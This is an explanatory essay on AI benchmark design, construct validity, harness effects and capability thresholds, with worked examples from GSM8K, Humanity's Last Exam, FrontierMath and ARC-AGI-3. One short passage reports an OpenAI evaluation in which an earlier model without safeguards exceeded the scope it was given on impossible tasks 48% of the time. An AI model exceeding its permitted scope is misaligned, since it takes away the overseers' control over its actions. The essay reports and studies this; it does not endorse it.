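# Choosing AI benchmarks and deciding which capability thresholds matter

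## What a benchmark and a capability threshold are

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring them, that researchers use to compare AI systems. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that triggers a decision when an AI system reaches it. For example, a company might commit to stronger safeguards for any model that can do a day's programming without supervision. Thresholds depend on benchmarks and other tests because nobody can observe an ability directly. Someone has to pick tasks, run the system on them, count the successes and infer the ability from the count.

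Benchmarks are one way to find out what a system can do. Developers also monitor real use, study their users and ask experts to examine the output. In a January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST said that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" but may suit organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

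### The parts of a benchmark

GSM8K, for example, is a test of grade-school mathematics that OpenAI released with 7,500 problems for training language models and about 1,000 for testing them (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*). *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, uses GSM8K as its worked example. It separates what GSM8K's makers wanted to measure from the questions, the scoring rule and the conclusions people draw.

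The *target behaviour* is the ability a benchmark's makers want to measure, here multi-step mathematical reasoning. The *items* are the questions or tasks. In one item, Mrs. Lim's cows gave 68 gallons of milk yesterday morning, 82 gallons yesterday evening, and 18 gallons fewer this morning than yesterday morning. She sells some of the milk at $3.50 a gallon and has 24 gallons left. The solver has to work out how much she earned, and must subtract, add, subtract again and multiply to reach the answer, $616. The problems take two to eight steps and require no more than early algebra.

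The *grader* is the procedure that marks an answer. It can be a program that compares text, a set of software tests, a person or another language model. GSM8K uses exact match, so if the correct answer to a problem is 616, only that number is marked correct, whatever the working. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the correct number through flawed reasoning, which checking only the final number cannot detect.

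A score of 95% on GSM8K means that a model gave the expected number for 95% of the problems under the conditions of that run. Bean and colleagues accept such a score as evidence about grade-school mathematics questions, but ask for more argument when people use it to support claims about logical reasoning in general. The problems also test reading comprehension, so a wrong answer may come from misreading the question rather than from faulty reasoning.

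Researchers have argued over the wider claim since at least 2024. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested models on new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8%, a sign that their training data had included the test questions, while the leading models showed little or no such effect. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues generated variants of the GSM8K problems from templates. Adding an irrelevant detail lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 94.9% to 63.0%, and the researchers suggested that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

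*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a re-run from March 2026 with 945 newly written details, found the drop again, but not on the 117 details that a second language model judged truly irrelevant. Many of the others were ambiguous, and a sensible solver might have used them. The re-run is not conclusive, because the second model may have favoured details that are easy for models to ignore, but it makes the 2024 drop much weaker evidence of an inability to reason. A high score on GSM8K does not prove that a model can reason, either. It shows that the model can handle elementary word problems, and the best models have long since saturated the test, meaning that they score too near the top for it to distinguish between them.

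### What "objectively measured" means

A score is objective when independent scorers who apply the rule would agree on it. Anthropic's guide for test writers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. Exact match makes agreement easy, which probably explains some of its popularity. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact match for at least part of the scoring, while 17.1% used a language model as judge and 13.0% used human ratings.

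Scorers can agree on a score that is wrong. One of the three sample problems that Cobbe and colleagues printed has a wrong answer. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six, at which three people drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. They drink 22 of the 36 sodas, which leaves 14. The printed solution counts 3 extra sodas as drunk and gets 11. Every scorer using that answer key would mark 14 as wrong.

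When OpenAI's contractors re-solved a subset of the finished GSM8K problems, they still disagreed on 1.7% of them. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, later examined 300 of the problems, discarded 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one more, though elsewhere in the paper they put the error rate at 5%. By then the leading models scored around 95%, so faulty questions could account for as many lost marks as the models' own mistakes. The models still made some real mistakes, but these were hidden among the faulty questions.

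Even with a correct answer key, a test can measure something other than its target. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, took ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, removed the X-rays, and trained a small text-only model on the public training questions. On questions held back for testing, this model outscored all the leading image-reading models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in the wording of the questions and the structure of the benchmark, which the grading could not distinguish from reading an X-ray. A top score on ReXVQA is therefore poor evidence of skill with X-rays, since a system without that skill can earn one, though the experiment does not prove that models given the images ignore them. Measurement theorists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score is evidence about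 the target behaviour.

### The model and the system around it

A language model on its own turns an input into an output. To play a game or repair a program, it needs a *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, memory and prompts during a test and limits its time or spending. The score therefore measures the model and the harness together.

Researchers have tested models on GSM8K under different conditions. In the original experiments, by Cobbe and colleagues, a calculator did the arithmetic whenever a model wrote out a calculation in the right format. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), models worked on the same problems but did the arithmetic themselves. Cobbe and colleagues also had a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) attempt each problem 100 times, and a second model chose the best attempt. This method scored slightly higher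 than single attempts by a model with 175 billion parameters.

The gap can be far larger on tests in which a system acts over many turns. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one OpenAI model in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. At the "high" reasoning effort setting, Astra scored 54.8% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. Its best result in the Standard harness, at maximum effort, was 62.7%.

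OpenAI had made the same point in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported that those two features raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but the foundation's own runs of Astra support the same conclusion, and the foundation now reports both kinds of result. The Standard harness suits comparisons between companies, while the Provider Adapter gives a better idea of what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Scores from the two are not comparable, but many press reports compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The Next Web admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had made this comparison.

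A *human baseline* is the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level of each game, so its baseline describes only successful players. Astra, in the Provider Adapter harness, needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the benchmark's scale, although people can solve all of the games. GSM8K came with no human baseline in this sense. Cobbe and colleagues wrote that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem, but they did not report testing any students.

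### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Suppose a system succeeds at a task on 75% of independent tries. Over three tries, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once and, as Anthropic calculates, about a 42% chance of succeeding every time. A programmer who can throw away bad attempts cares about the chance of at least one success, while a company that lets the system answer its customers cares about the chance that it succeeds every time. Someone testing for dangerous abilities will usually want the chance of at least one success, since an attacker can keep trying.

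An evaluation can also test a tendency. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed the scope it was given. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the released product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. These are OpenAI's own figures for its own test. A rate of zero does not show whether Astra is able to exceed its scope, or how it would behave in a situation the test did not include.

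A success is usually stronger evidence about a system's abilities than a failure. A system that solves a problem without help or leaked answers has shown that it can solve it. If a system fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it a poor harness, as GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3% illustrates. *Elicitation* is testers' effort to get a model's best performance before they conclude what it can do. A score records what one system did on certain items under certain conditions, and attributing an ability to the system means inferring what it would do on other items and under other conditions.

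### From a behaviour to a decision

A capability threshold rests on a chain of inferences. The chain starts with a behaviour that somebody cares about, such as unsupervised programming, and runs through a test, a score, an ability inferred from the score and an effect in the world to a decision. It can fail at every link:

- Behaviour to test: the items may reward something other than the behaviour, as the wording of the X-ray questions did.
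- Test to score: the grader may pass bad work or fail good work.
- Score to ability: leaked questions can inflate a score, and weak elicitation can depress it.
- Ability to effect: some other obstacle, such as money, materials or people's reluctance to use the system, may keep an ability from changing anything.
- Effect to decision: the people in charge may have drawn the line at the wrong level, or may not act when a system crosses it.

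Faults in a grader are easy to miss even when its rule looks sensible. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, a program checks whether the agent has left the company's database in the correct state. Sometimes the correct response is to refuse a refund, which changes nothing in the database. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same problem in only 5 of the 115 retail tasks. Someone who sees only the final percentage cannot tell how much of it an agent earned by doing nothing.

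### Three things called thresholds

Writers on AI use "threshold" to mean a jump in a score, a jump in effects, or a line that policymakers draw. These thresholds can occur at quite different levels of capability.

A jump in a benchmark score may reflect a real advance in ability, but it is not enough to establish one. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% in the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. ARC Prize believes that this jump reflects a real advance. But OpenAI's two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's public-set score without any change to the model.

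An AI system's practical effects can change suddenly even when its benchmark score rises slowly. For example, if a system that handles refunds makes a mistake in one case out of ten, a person has to check every case, and the company saves little. If the error rate falls steadily to one in ten thousand, at some point the company stops checking, and its costs drop at once. On a benchmark, the last part of that improvement would appear as a rise from 99% to 99.99%.

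Strictly, a capability threshold is a line drawn by policy. Neither the score nor the world has to change at that level, just as nothing special happens in a driver's body at the legal alcohol limit. Policymakers also use risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, and compute thresholds, which limit the computation used to train a model, as a proxy for its ability. A developer that wants time to prepare safeguards has to set its capability threshold below the level at which it expects the effects to jump, so it has to choose the threshold before anyone has seen those effects.

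## Choosing and defining the behaviour to measure

Evaluators have to decide which behaviour to test before they can write test items or set a threshold. Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI system can debug software, which means finding and fixing faults in it. A psychologist might give the system puzzles about inferring a hidden rule from examples, since debugging draws on that ability. A manager might give it last month's bug reports. A security specialist might ask it to find a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Someone with a week and no budget might write short programs and ask which of four lines contains the mistake. Each of them could call their test a test of debugging, but a system could do well on one and badly on another.

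### Starting from a list of mental abilities

Psychologists have spent over a century giving people varied tests and recording which scores rise and fall together. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges the results in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and narrow ones such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives ten broad abilities a weight of 10% each and lists tasks for each one. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

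GPT-5 earned all 10 points for mathematics, all 10 for reading and writing, and none for storing new long-term memories. Scoring each ability separately exposes gaps like this one, but the total hides them. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that a severe deficit in one area usually impairs a person's functioning as a whole, and combines the scores with averages that penalise weak spots to varying degrees. The ordinary average of GPT-5's ten scores is 57%, but their geometric mean (multiply the ten together and take the tenth root) is zero because one of them is zero.

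*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's framework, which would score a system separately on ten faculties instead of giving a single total. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on private tasks and giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The score for each faculty would be the percentage of people whom the system outperforms. So far this is a plan, and the profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues also see large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition,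 attention, learning and social cognition.

Researchers disagree about what belongs on these lists. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed as one of their ten abilities, while Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Hendrycks and colleagues want to establish that a system has the underlying abilities people have, and they distrust tasks that it could solve by compensating for a missing one. Burnell and colleagues score what a system accomplishes, by whatever means. A system that writes notes to a file and reads them back the next day might therefore count as having a memory only under Burnell and colleagues' approach.

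*Position* (2025) rejects the use of human tests for AI because their designers calibrated them on people and nobody has shown that the scores mean the same thing for a machine. GPT-5's profile gives this objection some support, because it combines full marks in mathematics with no ability to form new memories, which would be a rare medical case in an adult. Developers can also game such tests. As *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains, a programmer who knows the type of puzzle can work out a general solution and write it into the program, much as happened with the ANALOGY program in the 1960s. Neither objection applies to everything on the lists. For example, remembering a customer's instructions from last week is useful whether or not a machine's memory resembles a person's.

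### Rating what each item demands

A list of abilities can also help researchers find out what existing benchmarks measure. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) defines 18 scales, most of them for abilities or fields of knowledge, that rate an item's demands from 0 (none) to 5 and above. For example, in one puzzle, Sally puts her marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look. This item might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Five people agreed on ratings for a sample of items, and GPT-4o, whose ratings closely matched theirs, then rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks.

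Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B averaged 62% on items that mainly required natural science, and its ability was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items would lower the average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3. This measure therefore depends much less than a percentage does on the mix of easy and hard items.

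Many of the benchmarks did not match their labels. A set of civil-service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other abilities. Three tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty, so they could not distinguish a fairly good system from a very good one.

The ratings also helped to predict which items a model would get right. Given one item that a model had solved and one that it had failed, Zhou and colleagues' predictor gave the solved item the higher chance of success about 84% of the time, or 75% on benchmarks it had not seen. Guessing would give 50%. The most accurate model in the study was OpenAI's o1, so the results are of little use for comparing current systems. They do suggest that a list of abilities can be useful for predicting performance, at least on text questions. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge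 that the link between the faculties on their own list and practical work still needs evidence.

### Starting from work, from a harm or from the grader

A test built from tasks people are paid to do doesn't need a theory of intelligence. Real work mixes abilities in the proportions employers need, and it includes the unclear instructions and awkward files that puzzles leave out. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly exclude such work and warn that their score does not directly predict automation. But it is rarely clear why a system failed a work task. One that gets a set of accounts wrong may have misread the request, forgotten a figure or lacked the bookkeeping knowledge. Burnell and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary, because tests of mental abilities explain failures and tests of work inform decisions about deployment. Lists of paid tasks also omit things that nobody legitimately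 hires people to do, including most of what worries safety researchers.

Researchers who test for dangerous capabilities often start from a feared harm and work backwards. For a break-in to a computer network, the steps might include finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and avoiding detection. The researchers then test whether a system can perform each step. Capability thresholds often rely on such harm scenarios because the results clearly bear on whether to add safeguards. But the tests can miss a route to the harm that nobody thought of, and a system that succeeds at every step separately may not be able to carry out the whole sequence. The usual average score can also mislead. Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks cites a 2024 study of dangerous capabilities by Phuong and colleagues, in which repeated trials showed that the models seldom produced their highest-scoring answers.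 The models could do the tasks but were unlikely to succeed on a given try.

The remaining approach is to test whatever is easy to grade. Few researchers would defend it as a principle, but multiple-choice questions are cheap, quick to mark and easy for others to check. But they are also easier to answer correctly, since guessing among four options scores 25% on average. Over time, choosing tests this way leaves whole areas untested. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the 20 benchmarks they rated required no modelling of other minds or spatial reasoning. Only about 300 of their 16,108 items were suitable for estimating a model's social ability.

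### The kinds of construct validity

Whatever the starting point, the test-maker has to show that the score is evidence about the target behaviour, which is the requirement of construct validity. Test designers collect several kinds of evidence for it:

- *Content validity* means that the items cover the important parts of the behaviour. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its authors choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so the questions cannot show how a model handles large ones.
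- *Predictive validity* means that the score forecasts performance outside the test. If a firm picks a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score, models with higher scores ought to make fewer mistakes on tax forms.
- *Convergent validity* means that the score agrees with scores on tests of the same or closely related abilities. Two separately built tests of continuing number sequences should rank models in much the same order.
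- *Discriminant validity* means that the score does not follow abilities it should be independent of. If scores on a mathematics test tracked scores on a reading test just as closely as scores on other mathematics tests, it would be hard to say which ability the test measured.

The tax-form and number-sequence examples come from Freiesleben's *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), which examines what such correlations can establish. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the ability being tested exists and causes the scores, which is hard to show for a language model. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask instead whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Freiesleben prefers Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 view that a word such as "reasoning" gets its meaning from how that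 ability is expected to relate to others. Researchers should therefore write down the expected relations before they build the test. If they expect the human pattern, for example, reasoning scores should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.

Suppose a model then scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Either one of the tests is faulty or the human pattern does not hold for language models, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, because methods for checking AI benchmarks are still immature. He also thinks it reasonable to start from the human pattern, since people who read that a model can "reason" will take the word in its human sense. That seems a sensible default, but a researcher who always attributed such results to a faulty test would never discover that abilities are related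 differently in machines.

### What the review of 445 benchmarks found

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark makers define the behaviour they measure. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model cut these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer answered the same questions about the target behaviour, the items, the scoring and the claims.

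Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning the term (such as "harmlessness") has several competing definitions or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a request in plain English. Convenience sampling (taking items from whatever collection is at hand) supplied some of the items in 27.0% of benchmarks and all of them in another 12.3%. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of them a reader cannot tell a real difference between models from luck.

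These figures are less exact than they look. Two reviewers independently read a random sample of 46 papers and agreed on whether a paper had defined its target only 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from random yes-or-no answers. They agreed 38% of the time on how the benchmark makers had sampled the items and 32% on how realistic the tasks were, though those questions offered more than two answers. The appendix also lists slightly more contested definitions than agreed ones, the reverse of the main text, so the evidence supports saying only that about half were contested. Statistical testing was rare enough that the finding would hold even if the reviewers had often disagreed about it.

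The review also covers only academic papers up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without peer review. The many tests of AI agents that have appeared since then may be more realistic.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the behaviour precisely, and state what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure that behaviour and control for others, such as following a fussy answer format.
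3. Choose items that represent the whole range of relevant tasks.
4. Explain the limitations of any reused data.
5. Check for leaked items, and keep some items private.
6. Report the uncertainty in the scores.
7. Study the errors to see whether they come from the target behaviour or from something else.
8. Argue explicitly that the test is a valid measure of something that matters.

They do not expect every benchmark to meet all eight, but they ask its makers to explain the omissions.

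### Turning "can it debug?" into a test

A company that wants to know whether a system can debug could begin with this definition: given a Python project and a user's report of a fault, the system changes the code to fix the fault without breaking anything that worked before, within two hours and without human help. This definition excludes finding faults that nobody has reported and explaining a repair to a colleague, which are different behaviours.

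The next step is to define the population of tasks, the full set that the sample is supposed to represent. The company might choose every bug that the maintainers of active open-source Python projects fixed in the past six months, provided a user had reported it first. If the model's training data ends before those six months, the model is unlikely to have seen the fixes.

A sampling rule stops the testers from hand-picking repairs. They could sort the repairs into three groups (one line, one file, several files) and draw 100 at random from each, with no more than five from any project. Small repairs are probably more common than large ones, so the overall score should weight each group by its share of all repairs. With 300 repairs, a score near 50% would be uncertain by roughly six or seven percentage points either way.

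The grader can be a program that runs two sets of tests hidden from the system. One set fails on the faulty code and passes on the maintainers' repair. The other checks that the rest of the project still works. Before relying on this grader, the testers should submit the unchanged code and confirm that it scores zero, which would have exposed the flaw in τ-bench's airline tasks. They should also ask programmers to repair some of the faults differently from the maintainers, because an equally good repair may fail tests written around another solution.

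Testers have to exclude faults that need special hardware, projects whose tests pass and fail at random, reports that already contain the repair, and complaints that are disagreements about design. They should publish these exclusion rules with the number of items each one removed. Exclusions can reintroduce convenience sampling unnoticed, since the faults hardest to test automatically may also be the hardest to repair.

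A second run, in which the system is told which file contains the fault, would help separate the difficulty of finding the fault from that of repairing it. If the score rises sharply, much of the difficulty was in finding the right file. A result of 60% on the original test would support the modest claim that the system repairs about 60% of reported faults in active open-source Python projects under these conditions. A bank with thirty-year-old code in another language would need to test the system on a sample of faults from its own code.

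### Narrow and broad behaviours

Broad behaviours may matter more than narrow ones, but they are harder to measure. The Python test is fairly easy to define and grade, but the company may care more about whether it can leave the system in charge of its software. That job includes deciding which faults deserve attention, asking users what they meant and noticing when a repair will cause trouble next year. Two competent teams could build very different tests of it, and a disagreement between their results would be hard to resolve.

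Freiesleben's solution is to build the broad score from narrow tests, with weights that follow from a stated theory. Readers can then inspect the definition, but somebody still has to choose the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues used equal weights, which are simple and transparent but still reflect a judgement about what matters. If they had given mathematics 15% and memory storage 5%, GPT-5 would have scored 62% instead of 57%. With those two weights reversed, it would have scored 52%.

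A broad average, reported with its component scores, is probably good enough for tracking general progress, but a decision about a particular use needs narrower evidence. A company deciding whether to let a system repair code without review would learn more from testing it on 300 faults in code like its own than from any overall intelligence score, provided it also checks the parts of the job those faults don't cover.

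## Tests of reasoning

A person or language model that answers a hard question correctly may have worked out the answer or remembered it. The difference matters more for models, because developers train them on much of what people have published, and a model that remembers one answer may fail on the next question. Test makers therefore look for questions whose answers no model could have read. They commission new questions from experts, invent puzzles that require almost no knowledge, or pose problems that nobody has solved.

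### New questions from experts

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains with OpenAI's support. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days.

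Marking a proof also takes an expert a long time, so FrontierMath uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as a large whole number or an exact formula. Glazer, Erdil and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* (2024), told problem writers to make the answers "guessproof", meaning that a model should have less than a 1% chance of hitting the answer without doing the mathematics. A random guess at whether an equation has a solution is right half the time, but a random guess at an eleven-digit sum of all the solutions is almost certainly wrong. A model can still get full marks by computing the first few cases, spotting a pattern and extrapolating to the right number, even if it can't prove that the pattern holds.

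*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers far more subjects, from classics to chemistry. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected its 2,500 questions from nearly a thousand specialists. Each contributor's question was first tested on several leading models. Questions with short exact answers advanced only if every model got them wrong, while multiple-choice questions could advance if one model got them right, since it might have guessed. About 13,000 questions passed out of some 70,000 attempts, and expert reviewers chose from those. A language model grades each final answer by comparing it with the answer key.

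Many questions in Humanity's Last Exam test knowledge at least as much as reasoning. One asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. An anatomist might know the answer, but nobody could deduce it from general principles. A high score is therefore good evidence of expert knowledge but ambiguous evidence of reasoning. FrontierMath is a better test of reasoning, though its problems also require a great deal of mathematical knowledge.

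### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Filtering out the questions that current models can answer keeps a test useful for longer, but it also distorts the scores. Suppose a model always fails half of 1,000 candidate questions and answers each of the others correctly half the time, so its true score is 25%. If the test-makers run it once and discard every question it gets right, about 750 remain, and its score on those is zero. On a second run it will get about 125 of them right, or 17%, without having improved. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores at launch were partly a product of the filter, and that small rises from near zero mean little.

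The filter also affects models unequally. It removes every question that a model used for filtering happened to answer correctly. Of the questions a later model can answer, it removes only those the earlier model also got right. Some of the later model's lead may therefore come from the filtering.

Third, the filter raises the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. If 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have this fault and models solve 70% of the sound ones, the filter removes 665 of the 950 sound questions and leaves 285. It keeps practically all of the 50 faulty ones, because a correct answer to a faulty question is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions therefore triples, from 5% to about 15%.

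### Errors in the answer keys

Audits of Humanity's Last Exam found similar or higher error rates. FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI systems for science, reported in 2025 that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It used its own literature-search system and had experts check a sample. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and the element may not be a gas or chemically inert. FutureHouse partly blamed the review process, which did not require reviewers to check a contributor's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

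The exam's organisers then ran their own checks and estimated that experts disagree with the answer key on about 15% of the public questions, and on about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. Some of the gap between 18% and 29% is probably due to the two groups defining a conflict differently. Even the lower figure is large enough to obscure a difference of a few points between two strong models.

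FrontierMath was no more reliable, although mathematics leaves less room for opinion. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, it released a second version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. According to the website systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

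If all 19 of those Tier 4 errors had caused the grader to reject correct answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original set. The true ceiling was probably higher, since some errors may have been harmless, but nobody could have worked it out from a score. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, which makes sense only on the corrected problems. Scores from before and after the correction are not comparable. Epoch AI needed AI systems to find the errors, and this will probably become the normal way to check an answer key as models overtake the people who write the questions.

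### Puzzles that reward quick learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, argued that high skill does not prove intelligence, because enough training data can give a system almost any skill. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires a new skill, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By this measure, if two people play a game equally well, the one who learned it in an hour has shown more intelligence than the one who needed a year.

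His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, applies this idea to coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so remembering the others should not help. The tasks assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, for instance that objects persist and that one shape can lie inside another. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in a task. People average about 30 seconds per task in the first version and about 300 in the second.

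ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) credits ARC-AGI-1 with detecting a real change in language models. Models that answered at once did badly on it for years, however large they were, and the first to do well were OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. But the paper concludes that both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 have become vulnerable to a subtler kind of recall. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Little in the test is then new to the model, even if it has never seen the actual items.

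During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. These are the usual ARC colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so the model had learned from ARC material. The public tasks have been online since 2019. This example does not establish how much of the model's score came from such training.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with 135 small games. Only 25 are public, and ARC Prize made the other 110 harder and gave them different mechanics so that practice on the public games would help less. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal.

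### One game and its scoring

In the game ls20, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can move in four directions. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes the levels of the preview version. On the first level, the player has to find an object that changes the shape of a key, use it until the key fits the exit door, and then go to the door. The second level adds pellets that restore the player's limited supply of moves. On the third, the key must also be the right colour, and on the last, the player can see only part of the map.

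Recalling familiar games can hurt a model's performance on reasoning tests. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays and reasoning records. GPT-5.5 mistook the game ls20 for Breakout and chose its moves accordingly. Models often identified what a button did without working out what it was for. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 won the first level of another game with a wrong theory of the controls, then kept that theory and got stuck on the second level.

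To set the human baseline, ARC Prize brought members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco and usually had ten or more of them play each game once. It kept a game only if at least two people finished every level. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 6 of 13 attempts at ls20 succeeded, as did 145 of 342 attempts (42%) across all 25 public games. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true in the sense that somebody solved each one, but most attempts at the public games failed.

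For each level, the baseline *h* is the median number of actions among the people who completed it (with an even number of players, the higher of the two middle counts). If the AI system completes the level in *a* actions, then:

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (*h* / *a*)²

A system that matches the baseline scores 100% on the level, one that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%. At that point the official run ends the attempt, and an unfinished level scores zero. (The formula printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the 1.15 limit before squaring. The official scorer, as *VISTA* (2026) reproduces it, applies the limit afterwards.)

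The game score is an average of the level scores, weighted by level number. The released version of ls20 has seven levels, so the weights add up to 28. A system that matched the baseline on the first four levels and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 28, or 36%. If it took twice as many actions on each of those levels, it would score 9%. A system's game score cannot exceed the weighted share of the levels it finished, however few actions it takes. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of the game scores.

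Counting actions prevents a system from winning by trying everything. Rudakov and colleagues wrote a program with no language model and no training that systematically explored the preview games. With up to 96,000 actions per game, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels. With a limit of 4,000 actions, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 5 levels of the three private games, while random button-pressing solved 6. A test that counted only completed levels would have ranked exhaustive search far above the language model, for reasons unrelated to insight.

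The forum commenter momom2 objects that the formula penalizes any performance below the human level and hides any above it, making the score nearly pass-or-fail. This is partly right. Astra needed about 52% fewer actions per level than the baseline in one run, and the cap hides most of that difference. But squaring explains little of why early models scored below 1%, since they finished hardly any levels. ARC Prize has since observed that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

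The score also measures efficiency only in actions, so it leaves out the computation between moves and the experience a model gained in training. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

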